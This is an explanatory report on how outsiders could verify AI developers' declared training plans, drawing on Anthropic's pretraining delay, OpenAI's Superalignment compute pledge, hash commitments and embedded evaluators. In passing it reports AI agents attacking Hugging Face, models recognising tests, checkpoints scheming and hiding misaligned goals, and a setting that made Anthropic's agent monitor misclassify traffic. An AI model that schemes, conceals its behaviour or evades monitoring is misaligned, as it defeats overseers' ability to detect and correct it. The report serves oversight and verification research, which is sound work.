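# Checking AI Developers' Declared Training and Deployment Plans Through Independent Technical Access

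## What a declared plan is and why it is hard to check

A declared plan is a public or confidential statement by an AI developer about its future training, computing power ("compute") or deployment. Developers often make such statements. A company may name the month in which it will start training a model, give the size of the training run, explain how it will divide its compute between research and customers, or promise to hold a finished model back from release. Verifying a declared plan means gathering evidence on whether it is true, using sources that the developer does not solely control.

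Outside groups have tested finished models for several years and have a little experience reviewing what a company has already done. They have almost never checked plans, so most of the relevant experience comes from related cases.

One recent plan shows most of the difficulties. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In it he announced that the company's next model would enter pretraining in January instead of November, a delay of "at least six weeks"; the quoted words come from a commentary at Tech Trenches, a software engineer's blog. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, gives his two main reasons. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, and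 to improve the model's alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour matches what its makers intend. Amodei added that no security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would postpone the run again if it had to.

### From pretraining to release

Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of building a large language model, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of data. Amodei said in a 2024 interview, covered in The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*, that this stage can take months and tens of thousands of specialised chips. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks and is adjusted towards whatever scored well. A training run here means one continuous effort to produce or improve a model, and it can include both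 stages.

Inference is running a trained model to get answers from it. Customers do this, and so do the developer's own staff, often long before release. Use by staff is called internal deployment. During training, the developer saves copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a working model that staff can test, use, or train further.

The computation used in a run can be measured in FLOP or chip-hours. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. For example, a hypothetical run on 20,000 chips for 60 days uses 20,000 × 24 × 60 = 28.8 million chip-hours. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the run uses about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Converting chip-hours to FLOP depends on the speed the chips actually sustained, which outsiders rarely know.

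### What a test of the finished model misses

Two testers can put the same question to a finished model and compare its answers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why even this falls short as a safety check. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally. Others depend on the monitoring and procedures around the model, which no test of the model will reveal. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo's example is the July 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The problem arose much earlier in development than any test of a final checkpoint.

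The gap Apollo described for safety is even wider for plans. Test scores on the next Claude will not show whether its pretraining began on 25 November or 10 January. The evidence is in schedules, job logs and chip reservations, all of which the developer owns.

A developer that owns the records also chooses which ones to show. A declaration is correct if what it contains is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing relevant. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows that a declaration can be correct but incomplete. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not doubled its pace. In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two, judged that estimate more likely too high than too low, and acknowledged that the true figure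 could plausibly exceed two. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read the private version and calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

The public sentence may well have been correct, but a reader could still have come away picturing 1.3. METR, which had the fuller text, reached a different view on one important point. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Amodei has conceded the general problem, writing in September that Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, yet "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*,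 took this as an admission that a long report may still be incomplete.

Completeness matters a great deal for the pretraining delay. Suppose Anthropic kept its promise about "the next model" but began pretraining a different model under another name in December. The declaration would be correct but incomplete, and people relying on it would not know that pretraining had begun.

### Why "we will not" is harder to confirm than "we will"

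If a developer declares that it will train model X, it can later prove that it did by providing job logs, dated checkpoints and staff accounts of the work, and it has every reason to do so. No equivalent record exists for a declaration that it will not train model Y, so a verifier has to check every place where Y could be in training and confirm that it is not being trained there.

A hypothetical developer with 100,000 chips has 100.8 million chip-hours available over six weeks (100,000 × 24 × 42). A hidden run of the size described earlier would use 28.8 million of them. The verifier would have to match more than 72 million chip-hours, about 71% of the total, to other work before too few remained for a complete run of that size.

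Anthropic's promise is stricter, though, because it concerns when a run *begins*. The first week of the same run would use only 3.4 million chip-hours, so the verifier must account for nearly 97% of the fleet's time to rule out an early start. Both percentages also assume that the developer uses no chips beyond the 100,000. Any undisclosed capacity that it rents elsewhere could be used for a run that no amount of matching would find.

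The November announcement mixed the two kinds of claim. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, lists the measures that came with the delay:

- Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.
- It had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.
- It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

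An outsider with modest access could check each of these against personnel lists, a tour of the cluster or the ticketing system. Confirming them would not help the outsider tell whether pretraining has started, because a company could do all of these things while training.

### Before, during and after

A verifier can ask different questions about a plan when the developer makes it, while the developer carries it out, and after it is over.

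When the plan is made, a checker needs to find out whether staff are really working to it. Internal schedules, chip bookings and budget requests from before the announcement would show this. For a delay, this stage matters more than the others, because the length of the delay depends on the original date, which is recorded only in old plans. The time for checking at this stage is also short. Amodei published on the last day of November, when a November start was already past or due that day, although the company's share prospectus had mentioned in October a delay of more than a month. His wording is also imprecise enough to fit either a move from 20 November to 1 January, which is exactly six weeks, or one from 1 November to 31 January, which is thirteen.

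METR's staff worked inside Anthropic at about the right time, from 12 August to 29 October, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they saw training and compute data and interviewed employees. A German repost of METR's findings, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, adds that the material included forecasts of future models' metrics. It is not clear whether those forecasts included start dates.

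While the plan is under way, a verifier can watch the job logs and see what the clusters are doing. This is the only stage at which anyone can catch a breach in time to stop it. But the only observation that could contradict Anthropic's plan is a run that began too early. Anthropic would keep its promise whether or not it started the run in January, because it reserved the right to extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress.

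Records remain after a training run finishes, and METR has shown that an outsider can get some of them published. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR reported three unreleased Anthropic models whose training runs finished in July, August–September and September–October 2026, plus an older unreleased model from 2022. This is nearly what a check on the pretraining date would need. However, METR gave only the months in which runs ended, and it identified the models by codenames that Anthropic supplied, which differ from the internal ones.

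In hindsight, it is easier to check whether a developer met a declared date than to learn why it missed one. In June 2024 Anthropic announced that it would release a model called Claude 3.5 Opus later that year. The model never appeared, and the promise disappeared from the company's website. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* collects the competing explanations. Bloomberg reported that the timetable had slipped, in an article about labs disappointed by their large training runs. The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Anthropic had finished the model, that it performed well, and that the company was using it internally to improve a smaller one. Outsiders could not tell whether the training run had failed or had produced a good model that Anthropic kept in-house.

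### "A pause you cannot see"

The sharpest objection to the November announcement raises the same difficulty. Under the heading "A pause you cannot see", Tech Trenches asked how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the pause had happened. It argued that nobody outside saw the original date and nobody outside will see the new one. All the evidence for the plan and its postponement comes from the company, which also judges when its safeguards are good enough to proceed. Tech Trenches accepts that something changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but says that Anthropic still controls the dates.

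Others doubted Anthropic's motive for the delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reproduces a post on X accusing Anthropic of missing its schedule by six weeks and rebranding the miss as "heroic moral restraint". The post gives no evidence, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it is right, because a cautious delay, a late delivery of chips and a failed experiment would all result in no training run in November. Outsiders would need records from the time of the decision to distinguish these causes.

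Amodei had already proposed a remedy in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on every frontier developer to take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access close to that of an employee. They would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei called this "the key step for *verifiability* of any pacing commitments" and pointed to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. If the problem with a risk report is that its author chooses the contents, someone else needs access to the underlying records. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made a similar case in a post carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*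 (2026). He argued that outsiders struggle to judge the pace of research because most of it happens inside the labs, and that more access gives reviewers a clearer picture.

Part 2 gives evaluators a smaller role in checking dates than the September essay might suggest. Mathur describes their task as assessing whether a company's safety practices and risk controls are adequate. Tech Trenches adds that an evaluator could judge where capabilities research ends and safety research begins, which matters for Anthropic's new 14-day wait before it uses a frontier model to help build the next. These judgements about quality and classification would not confirm that a November date existed or that no run began before January, and Lotz's account of the announcement mentions no evaluator who had confirmed either.

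Some outsiders may nonetheless be able to see when pretraining starts. Six METR employees have had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems since at least mid-October, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. It is less certain that the public will hear about it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. A start date should be easier to disclose, because it would help rivals far less than a research method would, and METR has already published the months in which three secret runs ended.

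Some critics doubt the arrangement itself. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, praised the commitment to embedded evaluators but judged that labs were not giving them the full employee-like access they had promised, because the labs have intellectual property to protect. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many social ties to the labs, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR holds inside the company.

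Staffing is a weak objection for a question as narrow as a start date, since one person with the right logs could answer it. A stronger objection is that the developer can revoke access. With no law requiring embedded evaluators, METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation. An evaluator who reports an early start may lose access, a risk they would not face if they confirmed that the promise was kept. Bank supervisors do not face that choice, because the law places them in banks. Amodei seems to accept the point. Part 2 asks Congress to require embedded evaluators at every frontier lab, and in it he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

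## Writing a plan that outsiders can test

Even an evaluator whom nobody could remove would need a precise plan to compare the logs with. Anthropic's promise to begin pretraining its next model in January does not specify which model counts as the next one or what counts as beginning. Engineers run small trial jobs before a large run, so a developer could describe the first two weeks of the real run as another trial.

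*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper on how states could check one another's AI development, divides the checker's job into four parts. The checker has to confirm that declared models and outputs were produced as claimed, that they have the properties the rules require, that the declared work accounts for all the use of known data centres, and that nobody has hidden data centres. A well-written plan makes the first three easier, but it can't help anyone find a data centre that the developer left out.

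### The fields of a checkable plan

Suppose a developer announces that it will "train our next model responsibly next spring and release it once it is safe". Almost nothing it did afterwards could contradict that promise. To make the promise testable, the developer would have to fill in seven fields precisely enough for a checker to know in advance what would count as a breach. The entries below are illustrative and use the 60-day run on 20,000 chips described earlier.

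| Field | What the developer writes | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Start window | The first job that trains the new model on more than 500 chips will start between 1 and 14 March | An earlier job on that scale |
| Compute ceiling and tolerance | 28.8 million chip-hours over all stages, plus at most 5% for crashed and repeated jobs | More than 30.24 million chip-hours in total |
| Sites | Clusters A and B, and no other owned, rented or borrowed chips | Any part of the run at a third site |
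| Type of training | Pretraining from scratch, then reinforcement learning | Weights copied from an earlier model |
| Permitted uses | Staff may test checkpoints, but may not use them for research or coding until the safety review ends | A checkpoint answering requests from the research team's tools |
| Release conditions | A named outside tester has had the final model for 30 days and has published its findings | A release on day 20, or before the findings appear |
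| Events that allow a change | Loss of more than 10% of the chips for a week, theft of model weights, or a government order | A change without any of these |

Some of these entries still leave loopholes. A developer that wanted to start early could begin on 499 chips, or split the work into several jobs of 400, so the plan should add together all jobs that train the same weights. The plan should also say what the tolerance is for. A tolerance of 5% allows this run another 1.44 million chip-hours, or three more days on all 20,000 chips, which is reasonable cover for hardware failures. A tolerance of 25% would allow fifteen more days.

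The last field, which covers events that allow a change to the plan, is the easiest to get wrong. Outsiders should be able to observe any such event, and the developer should not be able to cause it at will. "If competitive conditions change" fails the first test because the developer would decide what counted as a change.

A plan can be precise and still not be worth checking. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier might confirm that a model stayed under a set number of operations without knowing whether that limit reduced the danger.

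### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. At the start of *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the new team's effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date". Later in the post, it said that the 20% would be spread "over the next four years" and go toward solving superintelligence alignment, and that it expected many teams to contribute.

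The percentage therefore referred to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not to whatever it might own later. If a company had 10,000 chips on that date and 100,000 four years later, 20% of the original stock would be 2,000 chips, or 2% of the new fleet. "Secured" could also include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet installed.

The schedule was even vaguer. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source who said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of it in the fourth year. For a hypothetical 10,000 chips, which supply 87.6 million chip-hours a year, these readings give the following amounts.

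| Reading | Owed in the first year | Owed over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 17.5 million chip-hours | 70.1 million |
| 5% each year | 4.4 million | 17.5 million |
| 1%, 1%, 2%, then 16% | 0.9 million | 17.5 million |

The first-year figure varies twentyfold. On the last reading, OpenAI could give the team almost nothing for three years without breaking its word.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had already announced their departures. Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it had never received anything close to 20% of the compute secured by July 2023. Its share of the company's quarterly budget was far smaller, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".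 Kahn's sources were anonymous, some because they feared for their jobs or their shares. They agreed on the size of the shortage but not on when it began. OpenAI did not respond to his requests for comment.

Later that summer, a group of US senators asked OpenAI what steps it was taking to dedicate the pledged 20% or, if it was not doing so, what percentage it was dedicating (Senator Schatz's office, *Letter to OpenAI*). Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would continue to uphold its promise to give 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He added that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. His answer on compute gave no figure for what OpenAI had used so far.

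OpenAI's point about the team is fair, because the original page did mention other teams. But "safety-related research" is a much wider category than the one OpenAI first named. The 2023 page described the work on superintelligence alignment as an addition to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of current models. If the company now counts both towards the 20%, it has made the target easier to reach. Outsiders cannot tell whether it has met the target under either definition, and the four years do not end until July 2027.

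The company could have made its promise testable with a few more lines. For the hypothetical 10,000 chips, it could have promised 70 million chip-hours between 5 July 2023 and 4 July 2027, with at least 14 million in each year, for projects on an attached list. It could have said that it would count only hours when jobs ran, not hours that were budgeted but unused, and that it would publish the running total every quarter. By July 2024, the senators would have needed only that total to check whether the company had met its first-year minimum.

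### Fixing a confidential plan on a date

Developers will not want to publish start dates and cluster names where rivals can read them. A cryptographic hash lets a company commit to a plan now and reveal it later. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files that produce the same string.

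A bare hash of a short plan would leak. If rivals know that the plan takes the form "pretraining starts on this date at this size", they can try all 365 dates with 1,000 possible sizes, hash each of the 365,000 combinations and look for a match. A laptop could do that in about a second. The company therefore adds a salt, a long random string that it keeps secret, and the published value becomes

h = H(salt ‖ plan),

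where H is the hash function and ‖ means that the salt and the plan stand end to end in one file. With a salt of 256 random bits, rivals would have to try about 10⁷⁷ salts for every plan they guessed.

The procedure has four steps:

1. The company writes the plan, draws a salt and computes h.
2. It gives h to a registry, which publishes it with the date.
3. When secrecy no longer matters, the company releases the plan and the salt.
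4. Anyone can compute the hash again and compare it with the registered one.

If the two hashes match, the text has not changed since the registry dated it. The company can also hash each field separately, with its own salt, so that it can reveal the start date while keeping the sites secret. If Anthropic had registered its original November date in the summer of 2026, it could have revealed that field when it announced the delay and answered the complaint that no outsider ever saw the date.

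A match with the registered plan doesn't show that anyone at the company was following it. Staff could register a March start when the internal schedule has a January one, so someone would still have to check the plan against internal records, ideally on the day the company registers it.

A company could also register twelve plans, covering four possible start months and three possible sizes, and later open whichever one matched what happened. Every hash would be genuine. A registry can prevent this if it accepts only one current plan per training run from each developer, numbers every entry and amendment, and requires the company to open all of them by a fixed date. It should treat any entry the company cannot or will not open as a failed check, since otherwise the company could avoid revealing a plan by claiming to have lost the salt. The developer would also have to agree in advance that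 hashes registered elsewhere don't count.

Developers can have competing versions of a plan even without using cryptography. thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law and keeps another as its own policy. Anthropic is open about having separate documents, but a checker would still need to know which one governs a given decision.

### Changing a plan

Training plans often change for good reasons, and developers will soon stop cooperating with a verifier who treats every departure from the plan as a lie. But accepting every explanation afterwards would make verification useless, so the rules have to distinguish three cases.

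In an honest revision, the developer announces the change before acting on it, gives a reason and leaves the old text available. An unreported change is a departure from the plan that the developer did not announce, whether from carelessness, misunderstanding or a hope that nobody would notice. Anthropic's 2024 promise of Claude 3.5 Opus, which disappeared from its website, comes close to this. Deception requires that the developer knew the declaration was false when it made it, or took steps to hide the departure. A checker can establish an honest revision or an unreported change by comparing documents with logs, but needs evidence of what people knew at the time to establish deception.

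It is unclear whether OpenAI originally meant its pledge to cover compute for superintelligence alignment alone or for safety work in general. If it meant alignment alone, its answer to the senators announced a change a year late. Otherwise, the pledge was badly worded but had not changed.

An amendment notice should state which field has changed, the old and new values, the date of the decision, the event that allowed the change, and whether work has already begun under the new version. For a confidential plan, the company registers a new hash and keeps the old one.

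A materiality threshold sets how large a change must be to require a notice, for instance a start date that moves by more than a week or a compute total that rises by more than 5%. The threshold should be zero for sites and permitted uses, because a single undeclared cluster could hold an entire run. The registry should also measure each change against the original plan rather than the latest version. Otherwise, ten successive increases of 4% could raise the total by 48% without requiring a notice.

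Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, includes parts of such a system. Anthropic commits to publishing any new version of the policy on or before the day it takes effect, with a log of the differences. It also commits to reporting "noteworthy changes and deviations" from the safety practices in its last risk report, generally in the next one, but the policy does not define "noteworthy". Risk reports come out every three to six months, so the six-week pretraining delay could begin and end between two of them.

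### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic made the best-known open revision of an AI company's commitment in this same policy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the company's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, has no such requirement.

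Anthropic's stated reasons in the policy were that, if one developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It said that this situation had not yet arisen. In a separate announcement, Anthropic (2026) also admitted that its models had clearly come close to some of the capability levels that trigger stricter safeguards, and that it could not tell whether they had passed them.

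This was an honest revision by the test above. Anthropic published and explained the change on the day it took effect, before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its pledge. But it gave no advance notice, so people who had relied on the pledge learned of its removal only when it took effect.

How much it removed is open to argument. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, note that the pledge had always carried an exception in a footnote. At first the exception covered only an "extreme emergency". In the second version, Anthropic widened it to include cases where a competitor was about to reach one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published on the day of the change, makes a similar point and concedes that readers could easily have thought the company was binding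 itself. Many did, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the old rule as a "binary trigger". Widening the exception arguably mattered as much as the later deletion, so amendment notices should cover changes to exceptions as well as to the main promises.

Williams and Freund initially disliked the revision but came to accept it because they thought an honest account of constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep. They also describe a perverse incentive in the old policy, under which Anthropic itself judged whether it had crossed a threshold that could force it to adopt costly safeguards or pause. Anyone writing release conditions should expect the same problem and give that judgement to somebody else.

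Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In one, it is about to build a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build one. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic admits in its policy that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies. An outsider would have even less information, so this promise is a poor candidate for verification.

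### What happened when outsiders checked clinical trials

Nobody has compared a large set of AI plans with what developers went on to do. The nearest equivalent is in medicine, where researchers running a clinical trial must say beforehand, in a public register that dates each entry, which outcomes they will measure. Many countries require this by law. Otherwise researchers could measure twenty outcomes and report only the three that came out well.

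Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. They found each trial's protocol or, failing that, its register entry from before the trial began, and listed the outcomes specified there. They then searched the published report for each of these outcomes, and for any new outcome that the trial's authors had not flagged as new. A second researcher checked the work and a senior academic repeated it, which took one to seven hours per trial in all. When a trial's authors declared a change, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported.

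Of 67 trials, 58 (87%) had discrepancies that called for a correction. The researchers had named 97 primary outcomes, the main measures used to judge a trial's result. They correctly reported 76% of these and 55% of the secondary outcomes. They also added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new, an average of 5.4 per trial.

The headline figure of 87% depends on how serious a discrepancy must be to count. It includes trials with any discrepancy at all, even one missing secondary outcome out of a dozen. Only 13 trials, or 19%, failed to report a primary outcome anywhere. Goldacre and colleagues also cite a 2015 review of 27 earlier studies, in which the median share of trials with some discrepancy in a primary outcome was 31%. For a register of AI plans, these lower figures are a better guide to how often an important promise might not be kept.

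These numbers do not measure dishonesty. The team made no claims about motive, and most of the trial authors who replied in *The Lancet* misunderstood what correct reporting required. The problem of several plans can also arise in ways that look innocent. One trial had three different sets of promised outcomes, in two registers and a protocol from the same period.

The COMPare team found discrepancies more easily than it got journals to act on them. It sent the journals 58 correction letters, and they published 23, after a median delay of 99 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published none, and its editors said that interested readers could compare the documents themselves. *JAMA* also published none, and its editors said that inaccurate register entries were more a matter for the people who run the registers. All five journals were listed as endorsing the reporting guidelines that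 COMPare applied. A register of AI plans could fail in the same way unless some body is required to compare the plans with what developers did and to publish what it finds.

These percentages should not be applied to AI developers. They come from six weeks of papers in five prestigious journals, and there are so few frontier developers that one company's habits could dominate any average. Trial researchers and AI developers also face different pressures. Researchers may want a striking result, while a developer may want to start before a rival does. Developers also have ordinary engineering reasons to revise a schedule, which researchers do not have for revising a planned outcome.

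COMPare also had the advantage of written records of both what researchers had promised and what they reported. Its team could compare the two without entering a hospital, although it could not see which measurements the researchers had actually taken. Checkers of AI plans cannot count on having both documents, because a developer that starts a training run early publishes no paper to compare with its plan.

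## Evaluators inside the company and the records they read

The records that would show an early start are inside the company, so an outsider has to go in to read them. Anthropic has given a team from METR that kind of access, and OpenAI has a pilot with Apollo Research. Anthropic built its arrangement to assess risk, so anyone checking a training plan would have to work out how much of the access is useful for that purpose.

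### What METR's team can see at Anthropic

Anthropic announced the arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026. The six METR employees received company computers and office space, along with internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic's staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the six work apart from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see their material.

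Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models (how the networks are laid out). It fears the architecture could leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic reports, however, that Anthropic generally tries to share such details after internal approval when the stakes justify it.

Customer data has no bearing on a start date. Privileged material might be relevant if lawyers advised on how to describe the delay in the share prospectus. Architecture is a harder exception to handle, because engineers usually write it into the run configuration, the file that specifies what the training program builds. The same file lists the number of chips and the weights the run starts from. Anthropic could mask the lines on architecture and still show a checker everything they need.

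Roadmaps and chip bookings are not on the list of exclusions, but Anthropic has not promised access to them. METR has the same access as risk assessors, who may have no reason to see next quarter's chip allocation. Reuters says METR's reports cover risks, incidents and company practices. Checking a start date could count as reviewing "practices", if Anthropic agreed.

In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) described the role more broadly. Embedded evaluators would observe models during training and follow decisions about how staff build and deploy them. Delaying pretraining for safety reasons is one such decision. Anthropic also concedes in the post that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see.

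METR's study of research speed, which ended in late October, was a different project from the six embedded evaluators' work. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said so when METR published the study, according to Boston 25 News's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The six evaluators therefore may not have read the training and compute data that the study's team read.

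### GovAI's seven questions

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a GovAI paper (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), is the most detailed guide to such arrangements. It sets out seven questions that a developer and its evaluators should settle before work begins. Its recommendations concern a developer's internal use of AI agents, which are systems that act on the developer's computers with little supervision. The last column of the table below applies each question to a promised start date.

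| Question | What GovAI recommends | What a check on a start date needs |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on what agents can do, and model alignment | Roadmaps, chip bookings and job logs |
| How do they gather information? | Through infrastructure, staff and documents, with the access of an equivalent employee | The access of someone who schedules training |
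| How long do they stay? | Continuously | From before the announcement until after the promised date |
| When do they look? | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes | Without notice, in the weeks when an early start is most likely |
| What terms apply? | Access, security, independence and legal protection, all agreed beforehand | A right to old versions of documents |
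| How do they disclose findings? | In detailed reports at least every quarter | In a dated answer soon after the deadline |
| Who hears about serious problems? | A senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and eventually government | Somebody who can stop a run the same day |

Charnock and colleagues say embedded assessments could later be used to check compliance with "potential future pacing commitments", but they leave this outside the scope of their paper. Some of the safeguards they suggest would make that checking harder. To protect trade secrets, they propose physically separating evaluators from operations unrelated to the assessment and limiting their permissions to those of comparable staff. An evaluator studying agent monitoring would then be kept away from the people who schedule training runs.

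The earlier visits were small. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents. In July and August METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. Neither visit was about plans, but the March one produced a finding useful for checking them. METR found that changing a single setting caused Anthropic's system to misclassify an agent's traffic, which made monitoring much less likely. It called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without knowledge of the company's infrastructure. Job logs also depend on labels, so if a setting decides whether a job appears as "pretraining" or "hardware test", an evaluator needs to know who controls that setting.

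### Testing one claim at a time

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) starts from a claim narrow enough for evidence to verify or falsify, such as that no intermediate checkpoint was gaming its training in pursuit of a badly misaligned goal. The developer cannot publish the sensitive evidence, so an outsider reviews it and reports only the conclusion. The public can then learn whether the claim held up without the report revealing more than a little about the training method to rivals.

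A start date suits this approach well. Suppose a company claims that "no job on more than 500 chips trained the new model before 1 March". Evaluators could disprove this by finding one earlier job that trained the model on 600 chips, but they would need a complete list of jobs to confirm it.

Apollo's larger proposal is the training-run assessment, a review of how a model developed during post-training, the stage after pretraining. Apollo wants these reviews mainly to catch scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals of its own and conceals this from its developers. A model might show signs of scheming halfway through training and hide them by the end. The proposal has three parts:

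- **Checkpoint evaluations.** The evaluator tests intermediate copies of the model, either by sending the developer a fixed set of tests or by querying the copies directly.
- **Data inspections.** The evaluator examines what went into training, including example answers, the tasks used for reinforcement learning and records of the model's attempts at them.
- **Process reviews.** The developer documents each intervention it made during the run, with what staff saw and what they changed in response.

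Dated checkpoints help evaluators check plans because they prove that training had begun by a certain day. Data inspections could confirm what type of training took place. Process reviews are the closest fit for checking plans because they record decisions and the reasons for them at the time. Apollo thinks developers would find process reviews much easier to allow than data inspections.

All three cover a run that is under way or finished, and none covers the start of pretraining. Apollo's post touches on promises about future conduct in one place. Developers who repeatedly adjust training to remove worrying behaviour may teach the model to hide it, and Apollo notes that any commitment to limit such adjustments would need outside verification. It is unclear how closely the pilot at OpenAI follows the July proposal, so the pilot may not cover future schedules.

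Apollo distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from secrets that fit in a sentence. A developer can protect the first kind by limiting how much data leaves its computers, but network controls can't stop an evaluator from remembering the second. The start date and size of the next run are of the second kind, so a company has to rely mostly on confidentiality agreements to protect them, which explains why developers may resist plan checks in particular. These secrets do lose their value over time, and a start date is worth little to a rival once the model is on sale.

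### Four levels of assurance

Two evaluators can both report that a claim holds on the basis of very different evidence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* to show this difference. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. As the level rises, they rely less on the company's word and examine more of the company. At the fourth level, they can rule out deception serious enough to change the conclusion.

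Brundage and colleagues recommended the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and called it the peak of practice in January 2026. They set the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies; it requires more non-public information and less reliance on company statements. They judged the third and fourth levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

An auditor working at the second level could probably confirm that a run started on 28 August. To confirm that no run started before January, the auditor would have to rule out a hidden one, which is possible only at the fourth level. Until that is feasible, an honest report would state that the auditor found no earlier run in the systems the report names.

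The paper also recommends that auditors attach conditions to their findings and withdraw the findings when those conditions lapse. For a plan, this can happen overnight. If an evaluator confirms on 10 December that pretraining has not begun, the finding does not show whether it has begun by 11 December. The paper lists compute allocation, governance records and staff interviews among the things auditors may need, which is close to a list of what checking a plan requires.

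### A plan check, step by step

Take the plan from the previous section, in which the first job to train the new model on more than 500 chips will start between 1 and 14 March and the run will use 20,000 chips. An evaluator inside the company could check it in this order:

1. Obtain the internal roadmap, with its earlier versions, and the memos in which managers approved the run. If the roadmap gives a January start, the declaration was already false or out of date when the company made it.
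2. Read the run configuration to find the internal name of the model, the number of chips and the starting weights. METR's experience with codenames shows why the internal name matters, since a search of the logs for the public name may find nothing.
3. Compare the configuration with the cluster reservations, the advance bookings that teams make for chips. A booking of 20,000 chips from late February needs an explanation.
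4. Read the log of the job scheduler, the program that assigns work to chips. It typically records who submitted each job, how many chips it used and when it started and stopped.
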